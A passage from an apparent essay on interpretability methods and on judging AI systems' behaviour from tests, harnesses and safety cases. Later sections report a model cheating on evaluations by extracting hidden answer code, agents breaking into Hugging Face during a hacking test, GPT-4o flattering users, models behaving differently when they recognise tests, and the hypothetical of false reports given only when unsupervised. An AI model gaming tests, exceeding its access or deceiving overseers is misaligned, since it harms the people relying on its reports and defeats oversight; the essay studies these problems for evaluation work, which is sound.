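where x is the list of activations, each z is the strength of one feature, and c sets the cost of using features. The second term helps to choose between directions that rebuild the activations equally well. For the activations (3, 4), 5 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8) have a total strength of 5, while 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1) have a total of 7, so training favours the single direction.

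As the tests on artificial data showed, this preference doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder finds the right features. The method also assumes that features are directions. An autoencoder could represent the circle of days with seven features, one for each day, but those features alone wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

### A graph for one prompt

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from one to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace these steps for a single prompt and applied it to an 18-layer language model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

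The researchers first trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features that are mostly inactive, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. When the researchers replaced the small model's MLPs with the largest substitute, which had 10 million features, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

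An agreement of 50 per cent is too low for studying the original, so the researchers correct the substitute separately for each prompt. If an MLP produces 10 at some point and the features produce 9, they add a constant 1, called an error node. With all these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. An error node has no inputs, so the researchers can't use the graph to trace where its value came from.

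Next they hold two non-linear parts of the computation fixed. One is the attention pattern, which determines how much each head copies from each token. The other is the number by which the model divides a list to keep its size under control. This helps for the same reason as fixing the fertiliser in the plant example, where growth was water multiplied by fertiliser. If we fix the fertiliser at 4 grams, growth becomes 4 times the water, which is linear. We can then say what each extra litre of water does, but we can no longer tell what changing the fertiliser would do.

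The input to any feature in the corrected substitute is now a sum,

input to feature t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …,

where each a is the activation of an earlier feature, token or error node and each w is the strength of its connection to t. The terms are the arrows of an attribution graph. Only the features' own thresholds remain non-linear. A full graph may have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

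### What the graphs showed about addition

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and separate paths that estimated the size of the sum. These paths joined at the answer, 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original model by reversing groups of features (setting each to the negative of its normal value). Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The graph predicted which path would be disrupted, but not the exact answer.

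Some of the graph's structure follows from how a feature works. Suppose a feature adds a number f for the first digit to a number g for the second and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive. Their sum is also the sum of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these is positive, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no such feature can detect all the pairs that add up to 5 and only those pairs. The model needs an intermediate step, and the researchers found features for particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9.

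Researchers could check a network's addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before doing so, they had misread some of these features from examples in ordinary text. For instance, they thought a feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes are harder to find in features that concern refusal or honesty, because nobody can list every case.

### Where the graphs stop

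A researcher can use a graph to predict which features and outputs will change within one prompt, and usually in which direction, if she strengthens or suppresses a group of active features. In the small model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the corrected substitute and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The errors grew with each layer, so the graph is a much poorer guide to effects many layers later.

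The tests in the original model were less strict than they might seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, as they had in the graph, so the tests couldn't show what would happen if a change also altered the attention.

This omission can remove the most important step. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the token that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al.,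 2025) extended the method to also explain attention patterns in terms of features.

The researchers couldn't trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also include only active features, so they don't show what would have happened if an inactive one had become active. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents a fact about an unfamiliar name, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive, so she has to know to add them to the graph herself.

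In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The detailed examples it published are successes, so they show what the method can do but not how often it works. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from five organisations have since collaborated to replicate and extend the method. This makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one laboratory's software or models, but the replications still rely on the method's built-in assumptions.

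Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and may differ from it elsewhere. They looked for a general feature for saying "during" by testing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve.

### When other parts make up for a loss

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by removing one of its parts, but the rest of a language model may compensate. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads help copy "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up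 for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Earlier research had shown that such self-repair is common but irregular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models while they processed ordinary text. Later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

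Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the step that divides each list by its size. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score of 10. Removing the head should lower the score to 9.5, but it also makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number. If this raises all scores by 2 per cent, the score becomes 9.69, and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5 without any other head having to compensate. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

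Gong and colleagues developed a way to find the backups. They rank the heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows when the three main heads have already been removed. Given a random backup and a random other head, this ranking puts the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the three main heads in this test with three others whose removal did similar damage, the ranking's success rate fell to about 40 per cent, so its success depends on removing the main heads in particular. Researchers therefore need to know the main heads before they can use this method.

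Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for a removed part were active all along, rather than backups that switch on when it fails. Suppose part A adds 1 to a score, and part B adds 0.6 − 0.6 × A, where A is part A's contribution. The score is normally 1, because B adds nothing. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.4, because B then adds 0.6. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 1. B appears to switch on when A is removed, although it follows the same linear rule whether or not A is present.

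Weakening A instead of removing it can show the difference. With A at half strength, B adds 0.3 and the score is 0.8. A backup that stayed off until A had almost disappeared would leave the score at 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues at Lexsi Labs did this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. While the models judged whether statements were true or false, the researchers varied the strength of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later parts that this signal could reach, 68 reliably responded to it, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at two strengths in between. The response levelled off beyond a full reversal of the signal.

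This is good evidence against sudden switching in the parts they tested. But they chose parts connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the results don't show how much self-repair elsewhere works the same way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a gradual response in another model, Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one by one, the backup response grew and other heads gradually stopped suppressing copied tokens. Cutting only the direct connections from these ten heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so at least some of it must depend on indirect connections.

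### Patching a direction

Researchers can patch a part instead of removing it, which means they replace its activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes to match. If a feature is a direction, they can patch only the component of the activations along that direction.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can mislead. Suppose a network has three units, which take the values x, 0 and x when the input is x, and its output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. With an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

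Now we patch the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for an input of 5. This raises the sum of the first two units from 3 to 5, with the increase split equally between them. The units become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which is correct for an input of 5. The patch works only because it activates the second unit, which the network never uses, yet the correct output makes the direction seem to carry the input. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in language models when they searched for the direction whose patch had the desired effect.

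Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also reject explanations that most researchers want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it has no effect, since a real network may spread information over many units and use only some of them.

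In the example, though, no ordinary input produces the values (4, 1, 3). The patch correctly shows what the network would do in that state, but it isn't evidence of how the network normally gets its answer. A researcher could discover the problem by checking whether the second unit ever changes on ordinary inputs.

### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

Pythia-1B, a fairly small language model, has 144 attention heads and MLPs in total. They form about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so nobody can test them all. But a large number of combinations doesn't prove that a search is hard, because there may be a shortcut.

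Suppose a single unit outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 6. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 4, 3, 1 and 1. When all four are 1, we can find a set of inputs that guarantees a yes, whatever happens to the others, by adding the weights from largest to smallest until the total is at least 6. The first two inputs are enough, since 4 + 3 = 7.

The shortcut fails when there are several layers, because the importance of one input may depend on others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that a computer can find the smallest such set efficiently for a single unit. For multilayer networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. A computer has to find a set of inputs and check that no values of the remaining inputs change the answer.

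Searching for internal parts is hard too. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding a system through its circuits remains computationally hard even if researchers overcome many other obstacles, and even if they accept an approximate answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the search and found many of them intractable, but also identified more modest versions that a computer can do efficiently.

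One modest goal is to find a circuit that would stop working if any single part were removed. For a given input, a program can do this by removing parts one at a time and putting back any that turn out to be needed. But suppose either A alone or B and C together would be enough. If the program removes A first, it has to keep both B and C, so it never finds the smaller circuit with only A.

Like the theorem about feature attribution, these proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to search, for example if their parts form fairly separate groups. But a small circuit found with an ordinary search program might not be the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is instead about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

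### Measuring the response of the whole network

Some researchers start by measuring how a network would respond to small changes in its training data or weights, rather than by looking for circuits. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced one such measure, called a susceptibility, in *Structural Inference* (2025). It comes from physics and uses linear response, which climate scientists also apply to small forcings.

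Suppose researchers add a small share h of legal text to the training data. They choose a quantity φ that depends on one part of the network and average it over many networks with weights close to the trained ones, giving more weight to those that fit the data well. The susceptibility is

χ = change in the average of φ / h,

for very small h. If adding 1 per cent of legal text raised the average from 2.00 to 2.03, the susceptibility would be 3, and we would expect 2.06 at 2 per cent. We couldn't expect it to hold at 50 per cent. The researchers can estimate it without retraining the network. In a model with 3 million weights, Baker and colleagues used a table of such responses to separate groups of attention heads whose functions were already known.

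A related theory, singular learning theory, deals with how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. Its central number, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the set of good settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. If ε is the largest error we allow, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly like

ε^λ.

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. If the error is u² + v², the acceptable settings form a disc. Reducing the allowed error to a hundredth of its value shrinks the disc's area to a hundredth, so λ is 1. If the error is (u + v)², the data constrain only the sum of the weights, so any increase in u can be cancelled by reducing v. The acceptable settings then form a strip, and the same reduction in allowed error shrinks its area only to a tenth, so λ is ½.

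In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether, as we might expect, the parts of Pythia-1B that matter most for a task are the most tightly constrained. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and checked whether it closed them correctly, for instance with "]" after "( [". Using only interventions, they identified 26 of the 144 heads and MLPs as the circuit for this task. Some of these track which brackets are open. When the researchers removed the directions that held this information, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent.

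In the fully trained model, the estimated learning coefficients ranked the 144 parts in a similar order to the damage from removing each one, with a correlation of 0.64. Ji and colleagues then used a simpler measure, how sharply the model's predictions respond to small changes in a part's weights, to follow the parts through 154 saved stages of training. Changes in this measure had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing the same part. But the correlation was nearly as high, 0.50, when they compared each part's measure with the median damage over all parts. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model and is little evidence of what any one part does.

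Measuring parts separately also misses redundancy, as does removing them one at a time. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. The sum of their measures correlated with the sum of the damage from removing each head alone (0.71), but not with the damage from removing all eight together (0.03).

Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task. For brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation in the final model fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

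## What this means for judging AI systems

Before a developer releases an AI model, somebody has to judge how it will behave in untested conditions. Researchers who look inside neural networks have so far mostly explained single prompts and small tasks, and some of their colleagues doubt that this work will ever help with that judgement. Both sides compare neural networks to living things but draw opposite conclusions.

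### Starting from the parts or from the whole

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against explaining models part by part. They regard large AI models as complex systems with huge numbers of parts and weak non-linear connections between them. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule of air. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to grasp might fill a kilobyte, a billionth as much. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if so short an explanation were possible, developers could have made the model far smaller. They also argue that such an explanation would leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

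Hendrycks and Hiscott think the results so far support their view. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that helped it with one kind of task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

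Their argument about size is the least convincing part. An explanation only has to answer the questions someone is asking, not reproduce everything a model does, and some of those questions have short answers. Their own alternative also loses rare cases, because a single pattern for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does. They add that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and infer that single parts reveal little. But the remaining layers may be compensating for the loss, as backup attention heads do.

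*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a stronger version of the argument from complexity. It suggests that advanced AI systems will be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict in detail what one will do without running it. One reader replied that coarse predictions would still be possible. For example, nobody can work out the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay accepts this but says coarse predictions will probably come from simple theories, such as game theory, not from a model's internals. It gives no proof of this, and the reader's comment suggests a counterexample, in which researchers might find a part of a model that computes whether the model is still being tested, then see what the model does when they alter the result.

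Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also think that researchers should study complex AI systems as they would organisms. Biologists look for mechanisms, so Kästner and Crook think AI researchers should too. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found that a group of units in its first five layers, with about 50,000 weights, detects curves. Early units respond to lines, and later ones combine lines and short curves into longer curves. To check whether the units were instead recognising particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves in different colours, and the units still responded. One researcher then used the team's explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

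Building a working copy is much stronger evidence than removing a part, because a wrong account of the steps would probably have produced a network that failed. But Kästner and Crook want to know how a whole system works, and a curve detector is a small part of an old image classifier. They hope that findings about one model will apply to others, which would reduce the work needed to study them. They support this mainly with a theoretical argument that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently tend to develop similar solutions.

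In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers sceptics by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than the organisms biologists study, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Networks are easier to access, since researchers can record and change anything in them. But a deterministic system can still be unpredictable, as the logistic map shows, and people wrote the training program, not the algorithm the network learned. Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved AI models, for instance by showing researchers how to help them handle longer texts. However, he counts almost any careful analysis of a model as interpretability, which makes this claim hard to refute.

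Potts concedes the most on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would for now rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

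Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that part of the dispute rests on the mistaken belief that a search for mechanisms must start with the smallest parts. A biologist can explain an organ by its cells or a neuron by its ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues conclude that networks may have no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But researchers could use this view to excuse any finding. When two autoencoders give different features for the same model, both sets may be useful or both may be artefacts, and only tests on new cases can settle which.

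Such tests could also settle much of the wider dispute. An evaluator could give the same model to a team that studies circuits, a team that studies overall patterns and a team that only observes behaviour. Each team would predict what the model does after changes that none of them has seen.

### Choosing between explanations of the same network

Researchers often have to compare explanations before anyone has run such a contest, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes criteria for doing so. An explanation must first be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, give a chain of causes and make predictions that could turn out false. Researchers can then compare the explanations that pass by their virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from several schools in the philosophy of science. These virtues include accuracy (how probable the explanation makes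 the existing data), unification (whether it connects different observations) and the use of general laws.

They consider three virtues the most important. A simple explanation takes little information to state. A fruitful one also makes new data probable, including data that nobody had when they devised it. And an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

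Suppose an explanation takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1/16. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −4 − 10 = −14. If an exception adds 3 bits and raises the probability to 1/8, the score falls to −3 − 13 = −16. If the exception had instead raised the probability to 1, the score would have risen to −13, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

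An accurate explanation of a network isn't enough to show understanding. A complete record of the network's calculations on one input is perfectly accurate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a valid explanation, but it is as complicated as the network and can't be used to predict what the network will do with other inputs.

Their criteria are easiest to apply to a dispute that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks to name that single shuffle for each of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles. One team concluded that the networks turn shuffles into matrices and multiply them, while another concluded that they sort shuffles into families, such as the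 24 that put a particular card on top.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, a network learns five evenly spaced vectors, and each shuffle's matrix only rearranges these vectors. The shuffles that send a given vector to the same place form a family, so both teams had seen part of the same mechanism.

To test the new explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Anyone can get such a figure by running the network on all 14,400 pairs, but someone who understands the network should be able to get one with less computation. Their program ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

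The new explanation therefore does better on unification, because it covers both earlier findings, and on simplicity, because it saves work. It should also be harder to vary, since a wrong claim about the vectors would weaken the guarantee. Its fruitfulness is less clear. It held for many networks trained on the same task, but for more than half of them the guarantee fell short of 95 per cent. Those networks may work differently, or the program's guarantees for them may be lower than necessary. The same team wrote the proofs for the new explanation and for its rivals, and someone else might have written better proofs for the rivals.

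Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs promising, but say that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. They also admit that interpretability researchers haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity. They assume that virtuous explanations are more likely to be true, which may not hold for trained networks. In the experiments with small networks that compute XOR, selecting for simplicity still left several possible explanations.

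### One model, two scores

Most evidence about new models consists of test scores, which depend on much more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. A program called a harness connects the model to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran each harness with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

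| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 61.5 points without reasoning and 35.9 with the maximum. The two settings interact, so no single number gives the contribution of either. Part of this interaction comes from the scale, because a score of 97 per cent has little room to rise. But the Standard scores aren't near the ceiling, and a little reasoning did worse than none with that harness.

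We could still calculate Shapley values. If the baseline is no reasoning and the Standard harness, reasoning's share is 14.7 of the 63.4 points gained and the harness's is 48.7. If the baseline is low reasoning instead, the shares are 22.9 and 58.2. The shares change with the baseline, as they did for water and fertiliser, and we couldn't use either pair to predict the score with another harness.

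Asking how much of the 99.9 per cent belongs to the model has the same problem, because neither the model nor the harness could score anything without the other. Comparing models makes sense only if everything else stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness. Even that comparison gives the difference between the models only for that harness.

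The harness matters because memory helps in these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On a public set of games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation, unlike a score alone, supports the prediction that preserving reasoning should help other models in games that require learning over many moves.

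### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

A score can also depend on what the examiner counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It calls this the model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

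If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

How we count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if we exclude those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so the same tasks could be longer than the horizon, equal to it or shorter than it.

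None of the three rules is simply correct, because each estimates what a model would do under different conditions. The strict rule comes closest to measuring what a model achieves when it can't cheat, but such a model might have solved some of the same tasks honestly. The lenient rule is useful to someone worried about what a model could do by any means available. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get different figures with the same rule.

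### What the tests leave out

Behavioural tests show directly what a model did and require no theory of how it works. However, Kästner and Crook note that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. Even 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the model can send emails or whether the user claims to be a doctor, give more than a billion combinations.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when three unusual conditions occur together, and each occurs independently in one conversation in a hundred. All three then occur together in one conversation in a million. A set of 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the combination, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Testing each condition separately wouldn't reveal the dangerous behaviour, because it requires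 all three.

If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests. But this limit holds only if conditions occur as often in the tests as in use. A new tool, a different harness or users who try to provoke failures can invalidate it.

Thresholds make it hard to extrapolate even when only one variable changes. Suppose a harness drops the oldest messages after 175,000 characters, and a user's first message told the model not to delete any files. The model might follow that instruction at 100,000 characters and at 170,000, then delete files soon after the instruction is dropped. Tests of the shorter conversations would not reveal this failure, but someone who knew how the harness works could predict it without running any tests.

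Conditions can also combine to push a model over a threshold that people have set. A company might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 per cent on a test of some dangerous skill. If the scores behaved like Astra's on the puzzle games, the model would need the extra safeguards when tested with one harness but not with the other. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to try the strongest harness that a user could plausibly build, though users may build a better one later. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

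### Explaining a failure afterwards

When a model fails in an untested condition, its developer usually publishes an explanation. Explaining a failure in a complex system is easier than it looks, because afterwards we know which of the many possible causes to look for. *The limited upside of interpretability* quotes ecologists who say that people can often explain in hindsight how interactions in an ecosystem produced an outcome, but that this may not help them predict the next one.

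Kästner and Crook describe a failure that has both a weak and a strong explanation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explanation implies that other written words and symbols should also mislead CLIP. The researchers found, for instance, that dollar signs laid over a picture of a poodle could make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

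An explanation based on motives also needs to be tested by its predictions. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. If so, agents given a full description of the scoring should have much less reason to break in, whereas the description should make little difference if they want the answers. Until someone safely compares agents with and without the description, METR's explanation is plausible for this break-in but weak evidence about what agents will do in future tests.

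OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation modelled on the incident. It can show whether the newer model repeats the behaviour in similar circumstances, but not whether OpenAI has removed the cause, because training might have changed the model's behaviour only in situations that resemble the incident. A better test would keep the supposed cause and change the setting, for example by giving agents a sales target with unclear rules instead of a hacking test with an unexplained score.

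### What developers and evaluators accept

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. They contain mainly behavioural results and sometimes omit details that readers need. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers couldn't find even the number of questions in Astra's internal test of how often it makes things up when they checked its system card. The number matters because a measured error rate of 2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 10 per cent if it comes from one error in 50 answers, but not if it comes from 200 errors in 10,000.

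Some system cards now include evidence from inside the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This was useful evidence because ordinary tests can't show how the model would behave if it were less able to tell that a situation was artificial. It didn't explain the model as a whole, and other patterns might still have let the model recognise artificial situations.

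Some evaluators want developers to go further and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments such a case might contain. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

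The argument from inability requires the least understanding, and evaluators rely on it heavily. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for the dangers METR considered. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR saw no risk-critical changes to its design, training incentives or access to tools. This reasoning resembles approximating a curve with a straight line near one point. It is reasonable while models differ little and stay well below any dangerous level, but it weakens as they approach one.

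METR couldn't rely on the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its lawyers had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a stricter standard in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He worried that a model could behave well in tests in order to pass them, so he wanted developers to show that they understand what kind of model they have trained and why training produced it. He didn't want to prescribe a method, and he left open how an evaluator would measure this understanding. Blind audits are one attempt to measure it.

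Lawmakers have used similar language less precisely. Kästner and Crook quote the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system should "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The final law requires only that they be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Neither version specifies how to check that understanding. Kästner and Crook suggest that governments could require some explanation of a system's mechanisms before people use it where mistakes could cause serious harm. They see the resulting delay as partly a benefit because it would give lawmakers time to catch up.

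An evaluator could make such a requirement testable by choosing 20 changes to a model, such as suppressing a feature, adding a tool or training it further on new text, and asking the developer to predict whether each change makes a certain behaviour more or less common. Someone who guessed would get at least 18 right only about once in 5,000 attempts. The evaluator should also compare the developer with forecasters who have seen only the model's past behaviour. If they also got 18 right, the developer's knowledge of the model's internals would not have improved the predictions. The changes should therefore include some for which past behaviour is a poor guide.

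### A claim that a model will not deceive

Suppose a developer claims its new coding model will not deceive users. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A model that repeats an error or plays a character says false things without deceiving anyone, and people disagree about whether AI models have beliefs or intentions. Not all concealment is bad, either. A method that detects hidden information might flag both a model that withholds someone's home address and one that conceals dangerous abilities from a regulator.

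The developer should therefore make a narrower claim, such as that the model will not report that its code passed a test when the record available to it shows that the code failed. The developer should also say which tools, harnesses and task lengths the claim covers.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. If a model writes 10,000 reports in tests and none is false, the developer can rule out frequent, open deception in similar jobs. But a model that gives false reports only when it detects no supervision would also pass. A developer who thought before the tests that there was a 10 per cent chance of having such a model should still think so afterwards.

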